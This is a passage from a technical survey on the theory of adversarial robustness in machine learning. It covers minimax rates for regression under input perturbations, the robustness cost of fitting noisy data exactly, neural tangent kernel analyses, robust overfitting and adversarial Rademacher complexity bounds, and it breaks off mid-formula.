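The robust test error of a classifier is an average over inputs, so an average is also the closer comparison in regression. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, take the worst squared error within δ of each input and average it over all inputs. For Hölder smoothness α, the minimax risk is of order

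n^(−2α/(2α+d)) + δ^(2·min(1,α)).

The same pattern holds for other powers of the error. The neighbourhood may differ from input to input, as long as the opponent can move inputs by a distance of order δ along one fixed direction.

An estimate can have a small average error without an attack but a large one under attack. Suppose g is zero on the unit interval, and an estimate is 1 at every multiple of 0.001 and 0 elsewhere. Its average error without an attack is zero, because the points where it is wrong have total length zero. With δ = 0.001, the opponent can reach one of these points from every input, so the average error under attack is 1. A robust estimate needs to be accurate throughout the neighbourhoods of most inputs.

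To prove the lower bound, Peng and Yang use a target that forces any accurate estimate to vary, because the opponent can exploit that variation. For α up to 1, the target rises and falls by about δ^α every 8δ, with flat stretches at the top and bottom. An estimate close to this target on average must also rise and fall by about δ^α, and an estimate that is not close already has a large error. For larger α, the target is a single smooth slope. The targets in standard proofs, which add small bumps to the function g = 0, would not work here because a nearly flat estimate of them gives the opponent nothing to exploit.

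An estimator that reaches the rate divides the cube into cells and fits one polynomial per cell, using the training points within a distance h of the cell's centre. The best h is of order n^(−1/(2α+d)) or δ, whichever is larger. The estimator therefore averages over a wider area when the adversary can make large perturbations.

This choice of h requires knowing α and δ. Peng and Yang also give a version that needs neither. At each location, it compares fits with different values of h and selects the largest h whose fit agrees with the fits for all smaller values to within the noise. This multiplies the ordinary term by a logarithmic factor, and nobody knows whether this factor is avoidable.

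Their measure is also close to the one used in TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' variant of adversarial training. With squared loss and equal weights, the TRADES risk minus the noise variance is between 0.5 and 5 times the risk under attack. They leave open whether minimising an adversarial training loss reaches the minimax rate.

### Targets that may have infinite peaks

A Hölder condition limits a function at every point, while a Sobolev condition limits only the average squares of its derivatives. Let s be the Sobolev smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives with a bounded average square. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved that the minimax average squared error under attack for this class is of order

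δ^(2·min(1,s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The formula has the same form as before, but the class contains much rougher functions. When s is at most d/2, they can be infinite at a point. One example grows like ln(ln(1/r)) as the distance r to its peak shrinks. It is unbounded, but at r = 10^−100 it has reached only about 5.4.

An estimate that follows such a peak is vulnerable, because the opponent can move every input within δ of the peak to its top. The optimal estimator avoids this by removing all oscillations finer than about δ. This loses little accuracy because the peak is extremely narrow and the error measure evaluates g only at the original input.

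Hou and colleagues proved that, for s up to d/2, no single estimator can reach the optimal rate for every δ, so an estimator needs δ to reach it. As n grows, an accurate estimator that doesn't use δ has to follow the peak higher and higher, and its error under a fixed attack grows without limit. An estimator that is given δ but not s can still come within a power of ln n of the optimal rate.

### The critical radius

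Below a certain radius, the attack term is smaller than the ordinary term, and the opponent changes the minimax risk by at most a constant factor. Setting the two terms equal gives this critical radius:

- n^(−1/(2s+d)) for s up to 1, and
- n^(−s/(2s+d)) for s of 1 or more.

For s = 1, d = 4 and n = 10⁶, the ordinary term is n^(−1/3) = 0.01 and the attack term is δ², so the two are equal at the critical radius of 0.1. At δ = 0.05, their sum is 0.0125, only a quarter more than without an attack. At δ = 0.2, the sum is 0.05, and four fifths of that comes from the attack.

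With a thousand times as many examples, the ordinary term falls to 0.001 and the critical radius to about 0.03. The radius shrinks because a weaker attack is enough to dominate the total when the ordinary error is smaller, not because the larger training set makes the estimator easier to attack.

The critical radius first rises and then falls as the target becomes smoother, as Peng and Yang found for the Hölder class. For d = 4 and n = 10⁶, the formulas give:

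| Smoothness | Ordinary term | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

As the target's smoothness increases up to 1, its variation within δ shrinks faster than the ordinary error. Above 1, the variation stays at order δ while the ordinary error keeps falling.

These rates also give a bound for classification. If the targets are labels ±1, g is the mean label. An opponent can make f disagree with the sign of g(x) only if |f(x′) − g(x)| is at least |g(x)|. For inputs where one label has probability at least 0.9, |g| is at least 0.8. The share of all inputs that belong to this group and that f misclassifies under attack is therefore at most the average squared error divided by 0.64. For α = 1, d = 4, n = 10⁶ and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 2%, apart from constants. It doesn't cover inputs with less certain labels,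 which must exist here because the inputs fill the cube and a continuous g passes through zero between the classes.

The rates are uninformative for data with as many dimensions as CIFAR-10. With α = 1, d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, the ordinary term is 0.993, almost the same as with a single training example. Smoothness of order 1 is far too weak an assumption for learning in so many dimensions, whether or not an adversary perturbs the inputs.

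### Adversarial training with smoothed targets

The estimators discussed so far are local averages and kernel methods. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) showed that deep ReLU networks can also reach the optimal sup-norm rate, but only with a modified form of adversarial training.

Imaizumi proved that ordinary adversarial training with squared loss and a training radius h can fail however large the sample size n is. For some choice of target, noise, input distribution and h, its average squared error stays above a fixed constant with probability at least one half. The largest error is at least as big as the average, so the method also fails in the sup-norm. It fails because it moves each input but keeps the target value from the original position, and this happens whatever the network's architecture.

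A straight-line example shows the bias. Let x be −1 or +1 with equal probability, let g(x) = x, and let the noise add +1 or −1 at random. For f(x) = ax with a between 0 and 1 and h = 0.1, the expected loss of plain adversarial training is

(1 + 0.1a)² + (1 − a)².

The true slope is a = 1, but the loss is lowest at a ≈ 0.89, because the attack adds less error to the noise when the line is flatter. More data bring the fitted slope closer to 0.89, not to 1. At a slope of 0.89, the largest error relative to the true values under an attack of size 0.1 is about 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the true line.

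Imaizumi's correction first computes a smoothed target Ŷ(x′) for every position x′, for instance the average target of the k nearest training points. The network then minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max { (Ŷ(x′) − f(x′))² : x′ within h of xᵢ },

so the target moves together with the input. For α up to 1, a suitable k is of order n^(2α/(2α+d)), or about 100 neighbours for α = 1, d = 4 and n = 10⁶. A Bayesian spline estimate works for smoother targets.

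The worst-case loss controls the sup-norm error because a large error at a single point raises the loss at many training points. Every xᵢ within h of that point includes the error in its own maximum, and these xᵢ make up a fraction of at least order h^d of the training points. The average worst-case loss is therefore at least of order h^d times the square of the largest error.

With W the width and L the depth of the network, the expected square of the largest error is at most of order

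h^(−d)·[ (WL)²/n + (WL)^(−4α/d) + h^(−d)·ζ² ],

up to logarithms, where ζ is the largest error of the smoothed targets. The term (WL)²/n comes from estimation and (WL)^(−4α/d) from approximation. They balance when WL is of order n^(d/(4α+2d)), and the total is then of order n^(−2α/(2α+d)) if the smoothed targets are equally accurate. (The paper prints the exponent 2α/(2α+d) for WL, which agrees with this only when d = 4α.) Since an estimator with an optimal sup-norm error also has the optimal order of error under attack, these networks reach the minimax rate for every δ, up to logarithms.

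The factors in h can make the bound useless for finite data. For h = 0.1 and d = 4, h^(−d) is 10,000, and the bound multiplies the error of the smoothed targets by 10⁸. The training radius does not have to equal the opponent's δ, and a large h gives a better bound.

The smoothed targets must be accurate everywhere, so they could serve as a robust predictor themselves. Imaizumi's theorem shows that a network can match them but does not show that it improves on them. The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss, which gradient descent may not do.

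### Very wide networks that stop early

Hou and colleagues proved a result about gradient training itself. It covers networks so wide that each weight hardly moves during training. The output is then almost a linear function of the changes in the weights, and training depends on the data only through the neural tangent kernel

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)·(∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ),

where the sum runs over all parameters θⱼ. The kernel measures how much a training step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x. In the limit of infinite width, it stays fixed throughout training, and this setting is called the neural tangent kernel regime.

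Training in this regime fits some patterns in the targets before others. If a pattern is an eigenvector of the n × n matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ), with eigenvalue λ, gradient descent with very small steps has fitted a share 1 − e^(−λt/n) of it by time t. This share is 95% when λt/n is 3 and 1% when λt/n is 0.01. Smooth patterns tend to have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first and fits most of the noise later.

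For targets with s above d/2, Hou and colleagues showed that stopping training at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) gives the minimax rate under attack. The network trains on unaltered examples with the ordinary squared loss, and the stopping time depends on s but not on δ. For s = 2.5, d = 4 and n = 10⁶, training stops at t ≈ 2,150, the ordinary term is 0.00046, and the critical radius is about 0.02. The theorem does not cover the earlier example with s = 1 and d = 4, because it requires s above 2 when d = 4.

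In experiments on a noisy sine curve, synthetic data in five dimensions and medical data with ten variables, the kernel predictor's error first fell during training and then rose as the predictor approached an exact fit to the noisy targets. This happened at perturbation radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. An actual network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units showed the same pattern when trained on ten points.

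The theorem extends from the kernel predictor to sufficiently wide networks, but the required width may be enormous. The bound on the difference between the network and the kernel predictor shrinks as the inverse twelfth root of the width, apart from a logarithmic factor, so reducing it tenfold takes about 10¹² times as many units per layer. The theorem does not cover narrower networks, whose kernel changes as they learn.

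## What fitting noisy data exactly costs in regression

Hou and colleagues' wide networks reach the best possible rate under attack because training stops before they fit the noise. Shi and colleagues constructed regression networks that fit noisy targets on a whole neighbourhood of every training point and still have almost the lowest possible clean error. Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that every estimator that fits noisy targets closely loses robustness, even under small attacks. The last two results are compatible because they concern different errors and very different perturbation radii.

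As before, g is the mean target, and the inputs have a density on the cube [0,1]^d that is bounded between two positive constants. The target noise has variance v. Distances are in the ℓ∞ norm unless ℓ2 is specified, and d stays fixed as n grows.

### Robust fitting with almost optimal clean error

Shi and colleagues reuse their classification network, but the teacher is now a ReLU network with fewer parameters than training points, fitted by ordinary least squares, with its outputs clipped to the range of the targets. Earlier work had shown that this teacher's clean excess error shrinks at the optimal rate, n^(−2α/(2α+d)), up to a power of ln n. The boxes again replace the teacher's output near the training points, now with the exact targets yᵢ, so the adversarial training loss is zero.

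This teacher depends only on the data, whereas the one for classification approximates the unknown mean label. Shi and colleagues put the network's size at order n·log n parameters, again treating d as a constant. (The width they state for the second layer, of order log n, is too small, because the construction needs one unit there for each box.)

The clean error stays almost optimal if the boxes contain little enough probability. Inside a box the network may be wrong by as much as the noise, so its squared error there is of constant order. Each box, including its sloping edge, has sides of at most 4δ, so the n boxes together add an error of at most order n(4δ)^d. For fixed d, this is no larger than the optimal error if

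δ ≤ n^(−(4α+d)/(d(2α+d))).

For α = 1, d = 4 and n = 10⁶, the optimal error and the largest radius are both 0.01, ignoring constants. The theorem's constant includes the factor 4^d, which is 256 here.

The theorem also requires δ to be below a third of the sample spacing q. For independent samples this is the stricter condition, since q is typically of order n^(−2/d). In the example, q is about 0.0003, so δ must be below about 0.0001.

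A weaker condition, δ < q, is necessary. Random noise makes almost any two targets different, and a network cannot output two values at a point where the neighbourhoods of two data points overlap.

### Bounds on the robust error

For robust error, Shi and colleagues need a teacher that approximates both g and its slope. A teacher could otherwise be accurate on average but steep in places, and the opponent could exploit the steep parts. They assume that α is a whole number of at least 2 and approximate g and its first derivatives to within √δ. The resulting network has

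order of δ^(−d/(2α−2))·log(1/δ) + n

nonzero parameters. For d = 4 and δ = 0.0001, the power of δ is 10⁸ if α = 2 and 10⁴ if α = 3.

If δ is below q/3, the robust excess error of this network is at most of order

√d · max{ δ, n(4δ + 2τ)^d },

where τ is the width of the slope at the edge of each box. The first term comes from the variation of g within the opponent's reach, and the second from the memorised noise. Every global minimum of adversarial training, in turn, has a robust excess error of at least

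v·p_min·n(4δ)^d − C·√d·δ,

where p_min is the smallest input density and C is a constant. (As in classification, the printed bound has 1/p_min where the proof needs p_min.)

The attack terms here are of order δ, whereas the minimax rate under attack contains δ² for smooth targets, because the losses differ. Shi and colleagues compare the prediction with the noisy target y, while Peng and Yang compare it with the true value g(x). Suppose the predictor is g itself, with slope 1, and the noise z is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. Against the true value, an attack with δ = 0.01 causes a squared error of δ² = 0.0001. Against the noisy target, the attacker can add δ to the size of the error the noise already causes, which raises the average squared error by 2δ·E|z| + δ² ≈ 0.008. Even the best robust predictor incurs most of this increase, so we can learn little from it about whether fitting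 the noise does harm.

### Why the bounds never match for independent samples

Shi and colleagues conclude that their upper and lower bounds have the same order when

n^(−1/(d−1)) ≤ δ < q/3.

In this range, the memorised noise is larger than the term of order δ. The range looks possible if q is close to its upper limit, n^(−1/d).

But when d exceeds 2, the typical spacing of independent samples, of order n^(−2/d), shrinks faster than n^(−1/(d−1)), so the range is empty for all but small samples. At d = 2 the two powers are equal, but q/3 is typically about 0.12/n, below the required 1/n.

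With d = 4 and n = 10⁶, the range starts at 0.01, so q would have to exceed 0.03, but q is typically a hundred times smaller than that. Every pair of training points would have to be more than 0.06 apart, and about 100 million pairs are closer.

Choosing the inputs deliberately hardly helps. A million points in the four-dimensional cube cannot all be more than 1/31 apart, so q/3 is at most about 0.005. A regular grid needs about two billion points in four dimensions, and about 10^70 in ten, to make the range non-empty.

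The counting argument from the section on label noise explains the problem for any input distribution. In regression, two training points conflict whenever they are within 2δ of each other, because their targets differ. If samples of a million points can usually be fitted robustly, only about two new inputs in a million are within reach of the memorised neighbourhoods. For bounded targets, these neighbourhoods add error of at most order 1/n, which is always below the ordinary error n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

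The upper bound of Shi and colleagues still holds for independent samples at such small radii, where its main term is of order δ. Their lower bound is negative at these radii, so it does not show that fitting the noise harms robustness. Evidence of such harm has to come from larger radii, where exact fits of the training points still exist but exact robust fits do not.

### What every close fit must pay

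Peng and Yang consider all estimators that come within a tolerance κ of every training target:

|f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ κ for every i.

With κ = 0 the estimator fits the data exactly. It need not be a neural network or even continuous, and it only has to fit the training points, not their neighbourhoods. The loss is again the average squared error under attack. For targets of Hölder smoothness α with all derivatives bounded, and for Gaussian noise, they proved that the minimax risk of these estimators is of order

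δ^(2·min(1,α)) + n^(−2α/(2α+d)) + A.

The first two terms make up the minimax rate without any requirement to fit the data. The extra cost A is the average, over inputs x and training sets, of

max { (|zᵢ| − κ)² : xᵢ within δ of x and |zᵢ| > κ },

or zero if there is no such training point. Here zᵢ is the noise in the target yᵢ.

A short proof shows that this error is unavoidable. Suppose g is zero everywhere, so that yᵢ = zᵢ. An estimator within κ of yᵢ at xᵢ then has an absolute value of at least |zᵢ| − κ there. The opponent moves each test input to the training point within reach where this value is largest.

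Peng and Yang show that no further increase in error is necessary. They start from an estimator that is optimal under attack and change its value only at the training points, by just enough to meet the tolerance. The resulting estimator is discontinuous, but a continuous version with narrow enough spikes at those points also works. Without an attack, such spikes add almost no error, which agrees with an earlier result by Chhor and colleagues that exact fitting leaves the clean minimax rate unchanged.

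If κ is at most a constant multiple of the noise's standard deviation, the size of A depends on nδ^d, which is proportional to the average number of training points within reach:

- If nδ^d tends to zero, A is of order nδ^d.
- If nδ^d stays above a positive constant, the error no longer tends to zero as n grows.
- If nδ^d exceeds a suitable multiple of ln n, the error grows like ln(nδ^d).

The error grows in the last case because Gaussian noise has unbounded tails, so the largest noise value keeps increasing with the number of values. If g is bounded, always predicting zero would eventually be better, because its error stays bounded.

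### A million training points in four dimensions

An example with α = 1, d = 4 and n = 10⁶ shows how the two groups of results are related. The inputs are uniform, g is zero and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The third column gives the minimax rate for all estimators, without constants. The last column gives the smallest error that any exact fit can have under attack, calculated from Peng and Yang's extra error for inputs at least δ from the edge of the cube.

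| δ | Training points within reach, on average | Order of the best error without exact fitting | Smallest error of an exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.010 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.010 | 0.16 |
| 0.0316 | 16 | 0.011 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 0.020 | 12.8 |

(An exact fit can have the smaller error in the first row only because this column takes g = 0 as known. For an unknown g, the ordinary error comes on top.)

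Shi and colleagues' theorems apply to a typical independent sample only up to about the first row, where fitting the noise adds almost no error. It starts to matter at a δ of about 0.01, where the added error is of the same order as the ordinary error. From about 0.03, nearly every input has a noisy training point within reach of the attack, and an exact fit has an error several times the noise variance. The attack does not change the order of the best estimator's error until δ reaches about 0.1, so the large errors between 0.03 and 0.1 come from fitting the noise, not from the difficulty of the regression problem.

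The radius 0.01 also appeared in Shi and colleagues' condition for clean error. Peng and Yang obtain the same formula, n^(−(4α+d)/(d(2α+d))), for the radius above which an exact fit no longer achieves the ordinary rate when d is at most 4. Both calculations compare the ordinary error with the volume of n boxes of width proportional to δ. In Shi and colleagues' network, the output follows the noise inside these boxes even without an attack. For an estimator that fits only the training points, the boxes contain the inputs that an opponent can move onto a training point.

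Shi and colleagues prove only that some minimisers of adversarial training are good, whereas Peng and Yang's lower bound applies to every estimator that fits the data closely, so at the larger radii no choice of architecture or training method can avoid it. The bound is for the worst-case target, but the simplest target, g = 0, is enough to prove the extra error.

At those radii, adversarial training with the same δ cannot reach zero loss either. At δ = 0.0316, a typical training point has about 256 others within 2δ, nearly all with different targets. Peng and Yang's bound therefore applies to networks that fit the unperturbed training data. A network trained against the full attack may instead have to average out some of the noise.

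### How closely a network has to fit the noise

Peng and Yang show that if the tolerance κ is at least a suitable multiple of √(ln n), the minimax rate is the same as without any fitting requirement. They call this the low interpolation regime and describe the fit as mild, but a tolerance this large hardly restricts the estimator. For Gaussian noise and the values in the example, their proof requires a tolerance of about six standard deviations to cover every δ, while even the largest of a million noise values is typically only about five standard deviations.

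If κ lies between a constant and (ln n)^t for some t below ½, the lower bound contains an extra term

ρₙ·min(nδ^d, 1), where ρₙ shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/n.

When δ is of order n^(−1/d) or more, the error cannot fall as fast as n^(−c) for any fixed c > 0. A tolerance of order √(ln n) is therefore almost necessary for the optimal rate.

In practice, an estimator can fit the data more closely than the asymptotic condition requires, because a smaller tolerance may be enough for a particular sample size. In the example with δ = 0.0316, a tolerance of three standard deviations adds at most 0.0065 to the error, less than the ordinary 0.01.

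Peng and Yang apply the theorem to networks whose average squared training error is at most a constant times v/n. This guarantees that no residual exceeds a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation, but it is a very demanding condition when n is large. The harm also occurs at larger training errors. Suppose again that g is zero, and that the average squared training error is 0.01·v, or 1% of the noise variance. Then at most 4% of training points can have a residual above half a standard deviation. About 32% have noise larger than one standard deviation, so at no fewer than 28% of the points the network's output is at least half a standard deviation from zero, which still gives the opponent many bad points to use.

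### Kernel interpolants

Earlier work by Donhauser and colleagues and by Hao and Zhang showed that exact fitting harms the robustness of particular linear estimators. Hou and colleagues study the function that a very wide network approaches when trained indefinitely in the neural tangent kernel regime. This function is the minimum-norm interpolant. Among the functions that fit every training target, it has the smallest norm, a measure of roughness defined by the kernel. If nδ^d tends to infinity, the noise is Gaussian and g is bounded, the interpolant's error under attack is at least of order ln(nδ^d).

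The proof uses the training points with the highest and lowest noise within δ of an input. The interpolant must match the targets at both points, and the gap between these targets grows as more training points fall within δ of the input. The argument requires only an exact fit to the data, so it covers any interpolant. It also holds for each bounded g separately, whereas Peng and Yang's theorem concerns the worst target function in a class.

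Hou and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds for every finite training time above n^(1+6/d). They first show that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is proportional to the smallest distance between two training points. This eigenvalue determines how long the slowest pattern in the noise takes to fit. For d = 4 and n = 10⁶, the threshold is 10^15, compared with about 2,150 for the early stopping time in the previous section's example with s = 2.5. The theorem does not establish how the error grows between these two times.

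A different kernel can make exact fitting harmless without an attack. Hou and colleagues adapt one from Haas and colleagues:

k(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + n^(−1/5)·exp(−‖x − x′‖ / n^(−3/d)),

where K is the neural tangent kernel and the distance is in the ℓ2 norm. The second part is a spike. For d = 4 and n = 10⁶, its width is about 0.00003, far less than the typical smallest distance between training points, so the spikes at different points hardly overlap.

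On the training set, the spikes act almost like a constant added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which has the same effect as penalising roughness. The fitted function is therefore a smooth, penalised estimate of g plus a narrow spike at each training point that makes up the remaining difference from the target. Away from the spikes, only the smooth estimate matters. Hou and colleagues state that this interpolant is consistent (its clean error tends to zero as n grows) for smooth targets that vanish near the edge of the cube.

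In five or more dimensions, the printed weight of the spike, n^(−1/5), seems too small to keep the smooth part from following the noise. The typical small eigenvalues of K's matrix are of order n^(−1/d), so they outweigh the penalty when d is above 5. A larger weight, such as n^(4/5), avoids the problem for any fixed d.

Under attack, the spikes' narrowness no longer limits the error, because the opponent can move inputs to their tips. The error is again at least of order ln(nδ^d) once training has lasted longer than n^(1+6/d). Hou and colleagues call this error infinite in their introduction, but their theorem shows only that it grows without limit as nδ^d does. The growth is slow. In the table, the error rises from 4.5 to 12.8 when the number of points within reach increases a hundredfold, from 16 to 1,600.

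They also tried to remove the spikes after training. For each test input, they evaluated the kernel predictor at random points nearby, discarded the most extreme outputs and averaged the rest. On one-dimensional synthetic data, this method kept the error under attack stable for training times up to about 10⁶. The method performed poorly on five-dimensional synthetic data and on medical data with ten variables.

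### Simulations and a test on car data

Peng and Yang compared six estimators on one-dimensional data with noise of variance 0.5. For the target x³ − x on the interval from −2 to 2 and 80 training points, the median errors over 100 repetitions were:

| Estimator | Distance from the training targets | Error at δ = 0 | Error at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Unrestricted | 0.072 | 0.158 |
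| Local polynomial, adjusted at the training points | At most 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Local polynomial, adjusted at the training points | At most 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm ReLU network | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three rows isolate the effect of fitting the noise, because their estimators differ only at the training points. They have the same clean error, but a tolerance of 0.3 triples the error under attack. The singular kernel gives infinite weight to a training point at its own position, so the estimate passes through every target. Its clean error is close to the ordinary local polynomial's, but its error under attack is five times as high. The ReLU network was inaccurate even without an attack and varied greatly between repetitions, so its result is weaker evidence.

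Peng and Yang tested neural networks on real data for 392 cars, using 300 for training. They trained a network with three hidden layers for 1,000 passes to predict fuel consumption from weight and horsepower alone. Between pass 30 and the end, the median error without an attack rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under an attack with δ = 0.1, on inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the median error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The median error was lowest at pass 30 without an attack and at pass 20 with one.

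The error under attack rose less sharply with all the predictors included. Peng and Yang attribute this to the higher dimension, but the added predictors also explain more of the variation in fuel consumption, which leaves less unexplained variation for the network to memorise. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of dimension.

### More data and more dimensions

At a fixed radius, an exact fit becomes less robust as the training set grows, because more noisy points lie within the opponent's reach. Peng and Yang call this consequence of their rates the curse of sample size. In the four-dimensional example with δ = 0.0316, the smallest possible error of an exact fit rises from 0.16 for 10⁴ training points to 4.5 for 10⁶ and 12.8 for 10⁸. The simulations show the same effect. For the target x + cos(3x) and δ = 0.1, increasing n from 80 to 300 raised the singular-kernel error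 from 1.233 to 2.246, while the error of the ordinary local polynomial fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

More dimensions have the opposite effect, because the same number of training points lie farther apart. The error of an exact fit stops tending to zero at the radius n^(−1/d). For n = 10⁶, this radius is 10⁻⁶ in one dimension, 0.03 in four and 0.25 in ten.

Peng and Yang suggest that fitting the noise may be a key reason why deep networks lack robustness. Their rates support this for low-dimensional data, but not for CIFAR-10. No CIFAR-10 test image is close enough to a differently labelled training image for a memorised label alone to cause a robust error.

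## Whether training finds robust networks

A proof that a robust network exists does not show that training will find it. Shi and colleagues' network, for example, has zero training loss whether its teacher is good or bad, so minimizing the loss does not favor the version with a good teacher. Theorists have analyzed adversarial training only in simplified settings, mostly with extremely wide networks or synthetic data. Experiments on CIFAR-10 show which of the predicted effects of data quality, perturbation radius and network size appear in practice, and how large they are.

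The experiments use the ℓ∞ norm with δ = 8/255 unless another radius appears. The numerical examples omit unspecified constants.

### Why robust training error becomes small

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training reaches a low loss on the training set if the network is wide enough. Training adjusts H weight matrices of size m × m and leaves the first and last layers at their random starting values. After each gradient step, it pulls every matrix back to within ω/√m of its starting point. The proof assumes that the inputs lie on the unit sphere and that the neighbourhoods of differently labelled training points do not overlap.

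Let η be the excess loss one is willing to accept. If the width m is at least of order

max{ ω⁹·H¹⁶/η⁷, d² },

then within about ω²H²/η² steps, training visits a network whose loss under attack is at most η above the lowest robust training loss in the permitted region.

The network is so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights, as in the neural tangent kernel regime. The attack can be any algorithm, even one whose result changes abruptly when the weights change slightly. The proof treats the attack as an adversary that chooses a new loss function at every step, a case covered by online learning theory. For two-layer networks, Gao and colleagues also proved that the permitted region contains a network with small robust loss, for some ω that does not depend on m. Adversarial training therefore finds a network with small robust training loss.

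For H = 2, ω = 1 and η = 0.1, about 400 training steps are enough, but the theorem requires a width of about 7 × 10¹¹, which means nearly 10²⁴ trained weights. Doubling ω multiplies the width by 512. Real networks reach low robust training error at a tiny fraction of this size, so the theorem explains why training can succeed, but not why it succeeds in networks that small.

The guarantee covers only the attack used in training, so a stronger attack may still find errors on the training points. It also does not cover new data.

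Gao and colleagues also proved that a class of networks able to fit any n points robustly has a VC dimension of at least order nd, whereas order n·log n is enough for ordinary fitting. Kim and colleagues' later argument gives a bound of order nd only when the balls around points of different classes almost touch.

### How long training can undo robustness

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, studied what happens when adversarial training continues for a very long time. They extended neural tangent kernel theory to adversarial training with squared loss. Their attack moves each training input in the direction that increases the loss for a fixed time, rather than searching within a fixed radius. In the linearised model, this multiplies the network's error at training point xᵢ by a factor aᵢ of at least 1.

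Averaged over random starting weights, the output of an infinitely wide network at time t is then

f_t(x) = K(x, X)·K⁻¹·(I − e^(−K·A(t)))·y.

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training points, K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training points, and y is the list of labels. A(t) is a diagonal matrix whose ith diagonal entry is the total of aᵢ over training up to time t. In ordinary training every aᵢ is 1, so every diagonal entry is t. The attack therefore only changes how fast the network learns each training point.

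Suppose there are two training points, K is the identity matrix, and the attack factors are 3 and 1. At t = 1, the adversarially trained network has fitted 95% of the first label and 63% of the second, compared with 63% of both in ordinary training. By t = 10, both methods have fitted more than 99.99% of each label.

In general, too, the exponential term tends to zero as t grows, and the output approaches K(x, X)·K⁻¹·y, the limit of ordinary training. Fu and Wang conclude that long adversarial training destroys the robustness it first created, and that early stopping works because it preserves the differences in A(t). Their derivation assumes that the perturbations are small and that the entries of A(t) keep growing.

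This result correctly predicts the direction of robust overfitting but overestimates its size. Rice and colleagues' network still had a robust test error of 51.4% after 200 passes, whereas the ordinarily trained network of Yang and colleagues misclassified every picture under attack. The predicted end state also has the wrong robust training error, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has an error of 100% and adversarially trained networks finish with almost none.

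The difference may come from how the proof models the attack. With squared loss, the modeled attack moves an input at a speed proportional to the network's remaining error on it. The attack therefore stops once the network fits a training point exactly, unless the attack's step size grows to compensate. PGD instead moves each coordinate by a fixed step, however small the error is. The proof also takes the limit of infinite width before the limit of infinite time. At any finite width, the linear approximation may fail before the robustness disappears.

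Fu and Wang tested their formula by choosing the entries of A directly. Their method, Adv-NTK, builds an infinitely wide network from 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and picks the entries that minimise the loss under attack on 2,000 others. For a network with three convolutional layers, this reduced robust test error from 98.69% to 73.21%. Adjusting learning speeds alone can therefore provide some robustness, although much less than ordinary adversarial training of larger networks on the full data set.

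### Learning the signal and memorising the noise

Li and Li analysed a setting in which adversarial training ends with the same pattern of four errors as on CIFAR-10. Each input consists of several patches, only one of which carries a signal about the label. The model is a two-layer convolutional network with a width of order nd, trained adversarially on these inputs. Li and Li proved that training passes through three stages and ends with a network that robustly memorises its training data. This network has low clean test error and low robust training error but high robust test error.

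According to Fu and Wang, the network gradually memorises the random noise in individual training examples. A simple case with made-up numbers shows why this produces the observed combination. Suppose the signal adds 0.2 to the score of the correct class, memorised noise adds another 1 on training examples, and an attack can lower the score by 0.3. A training example then still scores 0.9 under attack. A new example has unfamiliar noise, so it scores 0.2 without an attack and −0.1 with one.

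The network in this example has learned enough of the signal to classify clean data, but it has also memorised noise in the training examples, so the robust training loss doesn't show how weakly it has learned the signal. More training on the same examples can lower this loss by fitting the noise more closely, without improving how well the network has learned the signal.

Fu and Wang object that this analysis covers only two-layer networks and does not explain why a network loses robustness it already had. Their theory explains how robustness is lost over time but predicts the wrong end state. Neither analysis yet describes robust overfitting from start to finish in a deep network of realistic width.

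### Bounds that hold for every network in a class

Another approach is to show that every network with weights of a certain size has a small robust generalisation gap. The gap is then small for whichever of these networks training finds, so the proof doesn't need to follow the training process. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bound of this kind for deep networks that uses the true worst-case loss instead of a substitute.

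Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random patterns. Each training point gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the best correlation between these signs and the losses of any network in the class, averaged over all choices of signs. For losses between 0 and 1, it is at most ½, and a class reaches ½ if, for every choice of signs, some network in it has a loss of 1 at every plus sign and 0 at every minus sign. The adversarial version uses the largest loss within δ of each point.

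Let γ be a chosen margin, meaning the amount by which the score of the correct class must exceed the next highest score. With probability at least 1 − β, every network in the class satisfies

robust test error ≤ (share of training points with a margin of at most γ under attack) + 2·(adversarial complexity) + 3·√(ln(2/β)/(2n)).

The guarantee does not depend on how training chose the network. To use it, one needs an upper bound on the complexity.

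Two networks usually have different worst inputs near the same training point, so their worst losses are hard to compare. Xiao and colleagues solve this by comparing both networks at one common input. Suppose network 1 has the larger worst loss and reaches it at x₁. Network 2's worst loss is at least its loss at x₁, so the two worst losses differ by no more than the two networks' losses at x₁. Networks with nearly equal weights have nearly equal losses at any common input, so their worst losses are nearly equal too. It is then enough to cover the possible weights with a finite grid and count its points.

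For a fully connected network with H layers and P weights, the resulting bound on the complexity is of order

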